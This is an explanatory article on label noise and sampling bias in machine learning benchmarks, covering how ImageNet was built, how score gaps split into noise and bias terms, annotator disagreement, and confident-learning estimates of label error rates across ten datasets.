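# Label noise and sampling bias in machine learning benchmark datasets

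## What a benchmark is and how its score can go wrong

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers call the resulting program a model and compare models mostly by running them on benchmarks. A benchmark is a shared dataset with a scoring rule. Two faults are common in these datasets. Label noise is any mismatch between the recorded answers and the answers that careful judges would accept. Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the examples collected and the real cases to which people want to apply the score.

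### The parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split in two, a metric and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a 1998 collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The learning problem is to name the digit in an image. Each image comes with a label, the answer recorded for it. A model learns from the 60,000 labelled images of the training set and then names the digits in 10,000 other images, the test set. The test images are kept separate because a model can memorise its training examples, so a perfect score on those wouldn't show how well it handles new images. The usual metric is accuracy, the share of test examples on which the model's answer matches the label.

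A leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark score. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept an early MNIST leaderboard on a personal website. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) reproduces the February 1999 version, in which the simplest method misread 12.0% of the digits and the best misread 0.7%. Current methods misread about 0.13%, and researchers consider the benchmark solved.

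This arrangement arose in large part from funding troubles. By the mid-1980s, American agencies had grown wary of artificial intelligence research that promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, responded by introducing shared speech datasets and regular scoring, so that funders could see whether the research was improving. According to one colleague, researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

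Researchers now test language models the same way. MMLU, a well-known example, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and the labels are the answers in its answer key.

Training often happens in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a large general dataset. In fine-tuning, its makers adapt it to a particular task with a smaller, specific dataset. For example, a firm with two thousand photographs of diseased leaves would rarely train a model from scratch. It would fine-tune one already trained on a million ordinary photographs. Barocas and colleagues note that when data from a famous image benchmark are used in real applications, it is often through pretraining. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that fine-tuning can also help in testing. Nobody outside the company knows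 what data a language model was trained on, so evaluators can fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them, which evens out differences in their earlier training.

### How researchers built ImageNet

ImageNet is the best documented case and the one critics have examined most. The name can refer to a full database or to a subset of it used in a competition. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) presented the database, which then had 3.2 million labelled images in 5,247 categories and later grew to more than 14 million images. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, held annually from 2010 to 2017, used a subset with 1,000 categories, or classes. Practitioners who say "ImageNet" normally mean the classification data from the 2012 challenge.

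The classes came from WordNet, an English database that groups nouns with the same meaning into synonym sets and arranges the sets in a tree, with "husky" below "working dog" and "working dog" below "dog". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, describes how the organisers chose 1,000 sets, none above another in the tree. They first drew sets at random, then removed obscure ones by hand. For 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether models could make fine distinctions. About 120 of the 1,000 classes are therefore dog breeds, while only three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver).

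Deng and colleagues then searched for images of each class on several image search engines, using the WordNet synonyms. To get more results, they added words from the parent class, so for "whippet" they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They repeated the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one result in ten showed the intended class, so they gathered over 10,000 candidates per class on average, planning to discard most of them.

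To check the images, the ImageNet team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 49,000 people in 167 countries took part over several years. Each worker saw a set of candidate images with the definition of one class and a link to Wikipedia, and marked every image that contained such an object, whatever else was in the picture. Several workers voted on each image, and the number of votes needed depended on the class. To set that number, the team had at least ten people vote on each image in a first batch, then estimated how likely an image was to show the object given its votes. A single yes vote meant an 85% chance that the picture showed a cat, but only a 69% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Three yes votes and no dissent raised those chances to 99% and 90%.

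Each image that passed went into the dataset with exactly one label. As Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, the search query had fixed that label before any human looked. Workers could only confirm or reject it, and they did not know what the other 999 classes were. A photograph of a cluttered desk can therefore be labeled only "computer mouse", although a keyboard and a mobile phone, both ImageNet classes, are in plain view. When two classes look alike, a worker who sees only one name will also tend to accept it. ImageNet has 24 classes of terrier, for example, and two desert snakes that most people cannot tell apart, the Saharan horned viper and the sidewinder. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) traced one image labeled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the animal was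 a sidewinder.

The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors, a precision of 99.7%, which matches an earlier check on the full database. Later reviewers, who asked which of the thousand classes really fit each image, have found far more errors. Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the labels in the validation set are incorrect.

The 2012 ImageNet dataset has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Researchers ordinarily use a validation set to try out design choices, so that the test set stays untouched until the end. The ImageNet organisers kept the test labels secret and had teams submit answers to a server. The validation labels were public and more convenient to use, and most papers came to report results on those 50,000 images. For this reason, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and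 colleagues, 2019) uses "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet. Researchers can therefore see the labels of the images used to report final results, and tune their models against them.

The competition itself used top-5 error, a lenient metric that counts an answer as correct if the recorded label is among the model's five guesses. This allowed for images that had a single label but showed several objects, since a model might name another object first. But the metric ignores how wrong the other four guesses are. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer" for which a model guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan, and gets full marks.

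The winning error by this measure fell quickly, from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet, a deep neural network, won and prompted the field to adopt such networks. It reached 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), compared with roughly 5% for a trained human, and the organisers retired the classification contest. Top-1 accuracy on the validation images, which allows the model one guess per image, is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, and Volkov and colleagues find that most papers still compute it using the 2012 labels.

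### What a score estimates

Under the textbook account, a test score estimates how often a model would be right on fresh examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for this: the test data are independent of the model, they are drawn at random from one fixed source, and there are enough of them. If these hold, the score will be close to the model's expected accuracy on further examples from that source, labeled in the same way. But a user of a plant-recognition app wants correct answers on their own photos, rather than agreement with labels that a hurried worker approved for images a search engine returned in 2012.

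Some notation makes the difference exact. Let p be the target population, meaning the real cases to which somebody wants the score to apply. Let q be the collected sample, or more precisely the endless supply of examples that the same collection process would turn out. For an example x, write f(x) for the model's answer, y* for the right label and y' for the recorded one. The score estimates P_q(f(x)=y'), the probability that the model agrees with the recorded label on a collected example. Users want P_p(f(x)=y*), the probability that it is right on a real case. If we subtract one from the other and slip in a middle quantity, the model's true accuracy on the collected examples, the gap falls into two parts:

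P_q(f(x)=y') − P_p(f(x)=y*) = [P_q(f(x)=y') − P_q(f(x)=y*)] + [P_q(f(x)=y*) − P_p(f(x)=y*)]

The first bracketed term is due to label noise and the second to sampling bias. Recht and colleagues broke down the difference between a model's scores on an old and a new test set in the same way.

In the label-noise bracket, examples with a correct label cancel out because the two accuracies agree on them. The bracket therefore equals the share of examples on which the model repeats a wrong recorded label, minus the share on which it gives the right answer but is marked wrong. A model that doesn't reproduce the dataset's mistakes scores too low, and one that has learned to reproduce them may score too high. Researchers measure this effect by comparing original accuracy, the match with the recorded labels, with corrected accuracy, the match with labels that reviewers have fixed. On the 48,114 ImageNet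 validation images that show at least one valid class, Volkov and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 72.54% to 77.64% under the corrected labels. EVA-02, an image model from the family trained directly on ImageNet's labels, went from 91.33% to 91.38%. Label noise doesn't explain all of GPT-5.4's five-point gain, because the corrected scoring also accepts any correct label when an image has several.

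The sampling-bias bracket depends on the model as well as the data. An unrepresentative mixture of cases distorts the score only if the model is more accurate on some kinds of case than on others. For example, the score is too high if the collectors gathered too many of the cases the model is good at. The bracket also depends on the user, because p is the population the user has in mind, so the same test set can suit a photo archive and mislead a car maker. Training and test data can also come from different populations, as they did in the digits behind MNIST. The US standards agency NIST had taken its training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high school students, so MNIST's creators had to mix the two before splitting them again.

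### A worked example

Suppose a company wants an app that names garden plants from phone photographs. It collects a test set of 1,000 pictures from the web, of which 900 are clear close-ups and 100 are poor, meaning blurred or partial. Only 60% of its users' pictures are clear, and the other 40% are poor. The model names the plant correctly in 95% of clear pictures and 60% of poor ones.

The model is right on 855 + 60 = 915 of the 1,000 collected pictures, a true accuracy of 91.5%. On the users' pictures, its accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81.0%. Sampling bias therefore makes accuracy 10.5 percentage points higher on the collected pictures than on the users' pictures.

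Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 recorded labels are wrong. On those 50 pictures the model gives the right name 40 times, repeats the wrong label 4 times and says something else 6 times. The benchmark therefore marks 40 right answers as wrong and 4 wrong answers as right, which gives the model a score of 879 out of 1,000, or 87.9%. Label noise has lowered the score by 3.6 percentage points. Label noise and sampling bias partly cancel here, leaving the score 6.9 points above the 81.0% that users will get. If the company corrected only the labels, the score would rise to 91.5%, even further from what users will get.

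A second model may have learned the labellers' habits from a training set with the same mistakes. Say it names the plant correctly in 895 of the 1,000 pictures, but on the 50 mislabelled ones it repeats the wrong label 30 times and is right only 15 times. Its score is 895 − 15 + 30 = 910, or 91.0%. That is about three points higher than the first model's score, though its true accuracy on the test set is two points lower.

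### Random error

A third source of error, separate from both brackets, is chance in which examples end up in a finite test set. It makes a score vary around P_q(f(x)=y') even when the labels are perfect and the sampling is fair. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 88%, the 95% confidence interval is about two percentage points either way. Recht and colleagues calculate that it is at most one point either way for 10,000 images, and for ImageNet's 50,000 it is about 0.4 points.

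This random error shrinks as the test set grows, and statisticians know how to report it. NIST's *New Report* (2026) on AI evaluation distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error, and some pairs of language models differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe. But "similar questions" still means questions like those in the benchmark, so a better interval describes the uncertainty about q more accurately without improving the estimate of p. Collecting ten times as many images with the same search queries and the same yes-or-no check would shrink the random error but not the other two parts.

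Label noise raises the questions of how many recorded labels careful judges would reject, and whether correcting those labels changes which model scores highest. Sampling bias raises the questions of how much the collected examples differ from the cases people care about, and whether a model that scores highest on the examples also performs best on those cases.

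## Label noise: wrong labels, missing labels and real disagreement

Published counts of label noise often add together several different faults. Suppose careful judges look at an example x and list every class in the benchmark that correctly describes it. Call that list L(x), and call the recorded label y' as before. Four situations need separate names:

- A wrong label: L(x) contains at least one class, but y' is not among them.
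- A multi-label example: L(x) contains y' and at least one other class, so the recorded label is correct but incomplete.
- No valid class: L(x) is empty, because the example shows nothing that the benchmark has a class for.
- A disputed example: informed judges cannot agree on what belongs in L(x).

Ordinary scoring assumes that L(x) always holds exactly one class, the y* of the earlier formulas. When the label is wrong, a model loses a point for a correct answer. On a multi-label example, it loses a point for naming a different object that is also in the picture. If no class is valid, it can gain a point only by predicting the incorrect label, and on a disputed example its score depends on whose opinion the dataset records.

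Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels are incorrect. Nearly a third of these belong to images that have no valid class, and the rest are wrong labels. The estimate doesn't count a multi-label image as an error if its recorded label is correct. *Hard or Mislabeled* (Guo, 2026) applies the same rule to the same annotations but excludes the 2% of images on which the annotators were unsure. Counting every incomplete label as faulty too would give a figure of more than 40%.

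Missing labels matter even more in object detection, where a model has to draw a box around every object of certain classes and name it. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four detection benchmarks, including COCO. In COCO's validation images, they found 16,219 objects with no box and only 254 boxes with the wrong class. When they counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, the number of missing boxes fell to 2,685.

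### Hard cases from the ImageNet relabeling

The sidewinder recorded as a Saharan horned viper is mislabeled. The two species evolved a similar appearance independently, so a hundred lay annotators might well have confirmed the wrong label. Agreement among annotators is weak evidence that a label is correct when few people know the answer.

Another photograph is labeled "pier" but shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Both are ImageNet classes, so the image has two correct labels, and "pier" is clearly wrong.

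The computer mouse on the full desk is a multi-label example. The new annotation keeps "computer mouse" and adds seven classes, including the space bar and a window shade. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object. They found that the list then depended on how hard each annotator looked, since some objects covered only a few dozen pixels and were recognisable only from their surroundings. They changed the rule to include only objects that stand out on first viewing. A different rule would have produced a different number of multi-label images from the same photographs.

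A picture of a barbershop with a television seen in a mirror raises a different problem. "Barbershop" is correct, but whether "television" is also correct depends on whether a reflection of a television counts as one, which can't be settled by looking more closely at the image. The annotators decided that it does and marked the object as a reflection. Similarly, they gave a toy gun the label of the thing it imitates, with a mark for toys, drawings and other imitations. Excluding imitations would have been awkward for the triceratops class, because every ImageNet picture of a triceratops shows an imitation.

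Some class names don't match their images. "Ear, spike, capitulum" is supposed to mean a spike of grain, but most of its images show corn. Under the dictionary definition, most of those labels are wrong. Volkov and colleagues preferred to rewrite a definition to fit the images rather than discard them, and under the rewritten definition the same labels are correct.

Context can also fail to settle which label is right. Two of the photographs show people with a white, creamy substance on their skin. The annotators chose "sunscreen" for the one on a beach and body paint for the one that looked like a festival, but they admit that either answer could apply to both. Their software had a "not sure" button for such cases, separate from the button for images with no valid class. Guo compared the annotators' verdicts with an earlier human relabeling and found that, for 86% of images, the two agreed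 on whether the original label was right. Some of the disagreements on the other 14% must come from different rules about what to label, and some from mistakes by the relabelers.

### Three models of how labels go wrong

Researchers who study noise mathematically usually set these complications aside and assume that each example has one true class. They then write down how often annotators record each class as another. For K classes, these probabilities form a K-by-K table called a noise matrix. The entry in row i and column j is

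T_ij = P(y' = j | y* = i),

the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, set out the three standard models.

Under uniform noise, every label has probability δ of being wrong, and each of the K − 1 wrong classes has probability δ/(K − 1). Under class-dependent noise, the matrix can hold any probabilities, but they are the same for all examples of a class. Under example-dependent noise, each example x has its own matrix T(x), so a blurred picture can be more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp picture of the same thing.

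Here is a class-dependent matrix for three classes, with invented numbers:

| True class | Recorded as truck | Recorded as automobile | Recorded as frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Automobile | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Frog | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

If the classes are equally common, 14.7% of the labels are wrong. Uniform noise at the same rate would put 0.853 on the diagonal and 0.073 everywhere else, so annotators would call a truck a frog as often as they called it an automobile. With example-dependent noise, the probabilities would also vary between images of the same class. Half of the trucks might be sharp pictures with the row 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 and the other half blurred pictures with the row 0.45, 0.52, 0.03. The truck row in the table is the average of the two.

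Real labeling mistakes most resemble the example-dependent model. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected three labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Individual workers disagreed with the original labels on about 18% of images. They confused trucks with automobiles about 25–30% of the time, far more often than most other pairs, which rules out uniform noise.

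The three votes per image also show that workers tended to mislabel the same images. If every worker had the same 17.7% chance of erring on every image, independently of the others, with errors spread evenly over the nine other classes, at least one of the three would have erred on about 44% of images, and a majority vote would have been wrong on about 6%. The actual figures were 40.2% and 9.0%. Differences between classes could explain part of this overlap, but statistical tests by Wei and colleagues showed that error rates also depend on the image itself.

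Islam and colleagues show one way this can happen by degrading clean images step by step and having a pool of trained models label the results. As contrast falls, a dog in a photo loses its fur, ears and snout until it looks like a black cat. Specks of noise close the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looks like an 8. With some settings, the models' labels on CIFAR-10 were distributed more like human answers than the labels in an existing synthetic benchmark were.

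The error rate on a single example matters too. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) explains that theorists usually assume the chance of a wrong label stays below one half when there are two classes. Under that assumption, asking more people eventually gives the right answer. But lay people choosing between the two snakes could plausibly be wrong more than half the time, and then asking more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

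### Whether an error needs a right answer

All three noise models begin with a true class. Some critics deny that every example has one, and their argument can be set out in steps:

1. A recorded label is an error only if it differs from the right label.
2. It can differ from the right label only if the example has one.
3. On many examples, informed and careful people choose different labels, and they continue to do so when researchers collect more judgments.
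4. Where informed and careful people remain divided, no single label is the right one.
5. So on many examples the recorded label cannot be an error, and a "correction" only replaces one reasonable view with another.

The third premise is empirical, and the evidence for it is strong in language tasks. In natural language inference, for example, annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected 50 judgments on each of nearly 500 pairs. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) reports that they found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data.

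Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked annotators which relation a sentence from a medical text expressed between two highlighted terms. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence describing antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. Annotators split over a sentence about how, when antibiotics were scarce, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus, because it only hints that antibiotics work against the disease. Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement is informative because it shows which sentences are unclear. They also warn against removing it with detailed guidelines. One set of guidelines treated geographic relations as fixed, so annotators had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her leaving the city to get away from it. The guidelines produced agreement on an answer that many readers would reject. The ImageNet rules for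 mirrors and toys carry the same risk, although Volkov and colleagues limit it by marking the affected objects so that users can apply a different rule.

The fourth premise is much harder to defend. Aroyo and Welty hold a strong version of it, that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" and closely tied to agreement. If that were so, a crowd that agreed on "Saharan horned viper" would have made the label true, but the snake in Utah was a sidewinder whatever the crowd agreed on. Their own evidence fits a narrower claim about the meaning of sentences, which depends largely on what competent readers understand. Expertise can even mislead annotators about meaning. Given a sentence that merely mentioned a link between haemophilia and a joint disease, medical experts recorded that one causes the other because they knew it to be true, while lay annotators kept to what the sentence said.

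Plank takes a more moderate position, distinguishing human label variation, meaning plausible differences between annotators, from errors such as slips of attention. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that only one side can be right. In her view, a single true label makes sense for questions such as whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is, but often not for whether a comment is toxic.

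The best-known record of how people vary in labeling images is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) present in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They asked 2,571 people to sort CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images into the ten classes, with no time limit. Each person labeled 200 images, and the order of the ten answer buttons varied between people. An obvious image appeared after every 20 as an attention check, and the team excluded the 14 people who failed too many. This left 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. The team chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which makes people's answers vary.

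The votes mostly did not vary much. Guo reports that the most common vote contradicts the recorded label on only 0.8% of the images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) finds that the recorded label fits the votes closely on more than 80% of the images. When votes split, it is often because the image lacks detail. The votes on a blurry picture measure how well people can tell whether the animal is a cat or a dog, but one of those labels is still correct.

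Recent work has moved towards deciding task by task whether disagreement is noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places tasks on a spectrum. At one end, people disagree because of lapses or unclear instructions, which researchers can fix, and at the other they disagree because they must draw on their own beliefs. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume in advance that variation is either signal or noise. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences, still attack the whole idea of "ground truth" as a fallacy that treats human disagreement as technical noise.

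In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a test for whether a dataset's annotators are all aiming at one shared truth or each have a stable reading of their own. If the truth is shared, most of the variation should come from the items, because some are hard for everyone. If readings are personal, it should come from the annotators, and certain pairs of annotators should regularly accept each other's answers. In a dataset of 500 sentence pairs, differences between items were large, but differences in how strictly annotators judged each other's labels were slightly larger, and some pairs of annotators did tend to agree. Chew and colleagues conclude that personal readings describe the task better.

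The evidence for that conclusion is modest. Only four annotators took part, and every item was a pair on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Chew and colleagues also point out that two people may agree because they learned from the same guidelines, so the pattern does not prove that several answers are right.

### Labels that are wrong on any reading

Even if the third and fourth premises hold for an example, the conclusion also depends on the first premise, which there is good reason to reject. A label can be wrong even when there is no single right label. If L(x) contains two defensible answers out of ten, the other eight are still wrong.

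Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) based an experiment on this idea in *VariErr NLI* and produced the dataset that Chew and colleagues later used. They define an error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as a misreading or a slip. Four annotators labeled the 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still judged their own explanation for it valid.

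When the annotators reviewed their own explanations, they rejected about 11% of them. The average number of different labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so some of the apparent variation had been error, but much of it remained after the review. In one case of a clearly wrong label, the explanation for a pair of sentences about Jesuits in Asia was that the speaker does not understand, though neither sentence has a speaker. All four annotators rejected it, including the one who wrote it.

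Other cases are less clear. In one pair, the first statement is that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second is that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator labeled this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, but two of the others accepted it. The rule counts the label as an error because it considers only whether the annotator who gave the label later rejected it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues call their definition strict. It also misses mistakes that people repeat with confidence, so it would not count a label as an error if the annotator sincerely believed that the sidewinder was a viper.

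The share of disagreement that is plain error varies with the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two preference datasets, in which people chose which of several chatbot answers they liked better. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure annotation error. The share is very different for photographs of bridges and piers.

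### Scoring against a distribution of answers

If several answers are defensible, a benchmark could record how people's answers were distributed instead of keeping only the most common one. Peterson and colleagues compare that distribution with the model's own probabilities using cross-entropy:

−Σ_c p_human(c|x) · log p_model(c|x),

where the sum runs over the classes c. The result is lowest when the model's probabilities match the human shares. Suppose 60% of people say an image shows a cat and 40% say a dog, and the recorded label is "cat". Two models both answer "cat", but one is nearly certain and the other is not:

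| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cat and of dog | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| Accuracy | correct | correct |
| Cross-entropy with the recorded label | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Cross-entropy with the human votes | 1.85 | 0.67 |

The models have the same accuracy, and cross-entropy with the single label favours A. B does better when scored against the votes, because A gave almost no probability to an answer that 40% of people chose. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes a simpler measure used in the Learning with Disagreements competitions, the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. For A it is 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78, and for B it is 0. The competitions also test whether a model can predict the answers of individual annotators.

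This kind of scoring requires many judgments per item. Aroyo and Welty found that they needed about 15 annotators per sentence before the distribution stabilized. Collecting votes for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as densely as CIFAR-10H did would take about 2.5 million judgments, and annotators would have to choose among a thousand classes. Careless clicks also enter the distribution, and unless somebody filters them out, a model scores better for predicting them.

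The wording of the question also affects the votes. Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed class and collected at least 11 judgments per object. When they repeated part of the work without proposing a class, the class they had originally proposed received fewer votes in some datasets, such as Pascal VOC. They corrected the vote distributions for this bias before using them to score detection models. ImageNet's original workers also judged a proposed class, so their votes would probably need a similar correction.

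Most importantly, the value of a label distribution depends on who the annotators are. For a question such as whether a joke is offensive, the spread of opinion may be what a model should learn to predict. For the snake in Utah, scoring against lay votes could penalise a model for giving the right answer. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with testing models that handle images and text together, compromises by scoring models separately on the items where annotators agree and the items where they do not.

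## How label errors are found and how many there are

Researchers find label errors either by having an algorithm pick out suspicious examples and paying people to check only those, or by relabeling the whole test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used the first method on ten datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* and spent $1,623.29 on workers. Such a count leaves out every error the algorithm misses. Relabeling the whole set can catch those errors, but it costs much more, and the new labels contain mistakes of their own. Published estimates of the share of wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set run from 6% to 20%.

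### Confident learning

That study used confident learning, an algorithm that *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) assembled from several older techniques. It works because a model trained on mostly correct labels will often predict a different label for a mislabeled example.

The method needs the recorded labels and out-of-sample predicted probabilities, which are the probabilities a model gives to each class for an example it has not trained on. A model may have memorised the wrong labels among its training examples, so researchers split the data into, say, four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and rotate until every example has a prediction.

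Suppose there are ten images, five labeled "truck" and five labeled "automobile", with these invented probabilities:

| Image | Recorded label | P(truck) | P(automobile) | Counts as | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | truck | 0.90 | 0.10 | truck | 0.80 |
| 2 | truck | 0.80 | 0.20 | truck | 0.60 |
| 3 | truck | 0.70 | 0.30 | truck | 0.40 |
| 4 | truck | 0.40 | 0.60 | neither | −0.20 |
| 5 | truck | 0.10 | 0.90 | automobile | −0.80 |
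| 6 | automobile | 0.05 | 0.95 | automobile | 0.90 |
| 7 | automobile | 0.05 | 0.95 | automobile | 0.90 |
| 8 | automobile | 0.10 | 0.90 | automobile | 0.80 |
| 9 | automobile | 0.10 | 0.90 | automobile | 0.80 |
| 10 | automobile | 0.70 | 0.30 | truck | −0.40 |

The threshold for each class is the average probability the model gives to that class on the images that carry its label. For trucks this is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.58, and for automobiles it is 0.80. An image counts as truly an automobile if its automobile probability is at least 0.80, whatever its label, and as truly a truck if its truck probability is at least 0.58. If an image meets several thresholds, it counts as whichever of those classes has the highest probability.

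Image 5 therefore counts as a mislabeled automobile and image 10 as a mislabeled truck. Image 4 passes neither threshold, so it is not counted. Its 0.60 probability of being an automobile is weak evidence because this model gives automobiles high probabilities in general. A simpler rule that took the model's top class as the truth would have called it an automobile.

Four of the truck-labeled images passed a threshold, three as trucks and one as an automobile. The method scales those counts up to the five images with that label, which gives 3.75 and 1.25, does the same for the automobile label and divides everything by ten. The result estimates the joint matrix Q_ij = P(y' = i, y* = j), the share of all examples with recorded label i and true class j:

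| Recorded label | Truly a truck | Truly an automobile |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Automobile | 0.100 | 0.400 |

The two cells off the diagonal add up to 0.225, so the estimate is 2.25 label errors among ten images, or 2 after rounding. The method then ranks the images by margin, which is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class. Images 5 and 10 have the lowest margins, so they go to human checkers. Dividing each column of the matrix by its total gives the noise rates described earlier. In this example, annotators would record a real truck as an automobile 21% of the time.

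Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the method finds label errors exactly under certain conditions, even if the model's probabilities are somewhat off. One condition is that the noise is class-dependent, which does not hold for the CIFAR-10 votes that Wei and colleagues collected. Another is that each label is applied more often to examples of its own class than to examples of any other class. Sidewinders and vipers could break that condition. If annotators labeled sidewinders as vipers as often as they labeled vipers correctly, a model trained on their labels would learn the same mistake, and its predictions would match the wrong labels.

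The method also assumes one true class per example, so it can flag labels as wrong when the fault is in the list of classes. In ImageNet, it estimated that 645 images of missiles carried the label "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* found that the errors the method flagged in CIFAR-10 did not closely match those people recognise.

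### Ten test sets

Northcutt and colleagues made the first systematic count of label errors across many benchmarks, using ten of the most cited open datasets, six of images, three of text and one of sound clips. They used confident learning to flag likely errors, which cut the number of examples that people had to check, often by as much as 90%. Five Mechanical Turk workers compared each flagged example with typical examples of its recorded class and of the class the model predicted, then said whether it showed one class, the other, both or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose its recorded class, so the errors include images in which a majority saw both classes.

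| Dataset | Examples | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photos) | 10,000 | 275 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photos) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (web photos) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
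| QuickDraw (doodles) | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews (product reviews) | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sounds from videos) | 20,371 | 307 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%, with each dataset weighted equally. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked only a random sample of the suspected errors, and Northcutt and colleagues scaled up the result.

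Much of the spread comes from how the datasets were labeled. In MNIST, the label is the digit the writer was told to copy, so it is wrong only if the writer slipped or the digit is illegible. QuickDraw's labels are the words that players of an online game were asked to draw, and many players drew badly or gave up halfway. IMDB's labels come from the reviewer's own score, with 7 or more out of 10 counting as positive and 4 or less as negative. An "error" in IMDB is therefore a review whose text doesn't seem to match its score, and in 552 of the 725 cases the workers reached no majority. Many of these look more like disputed examples than wrong labels.

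The 2,916 errors counted in ImageNet also fall into several groups. Most workers preferred the model's class to the recorded label on 1,428 images and accepted neither on 293. Most saw both classes in another 597 images, and the workers were split on the remaining 598. They clearly rejected the recorded label only in the first two groups, which total 1,721 images, or 3.4% of the validation set.

On average across the datasets, about half of the suspected label errors were real, but the share was 15% for MNIST and 90% for AudioSet. Some false alarms were correct labels on unusual pictures, such as a close-up of part of an old sewing machine, or a picture labeled "airplane" that showed the runway from inside the cockpit.

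All these figures are lower bounds, because the workers never saw the examples that the algorithm had not flagged. To find out what it had missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,934 ImageNet images, one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged image from each of the 934 classes that had any. At least two experts judged every image, looking up unfamiliar classes online, and they took 67 seconds per image on average, compared with 5 for the workers. They agreed at first on 77% of the images and settled the rest together. They found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones.

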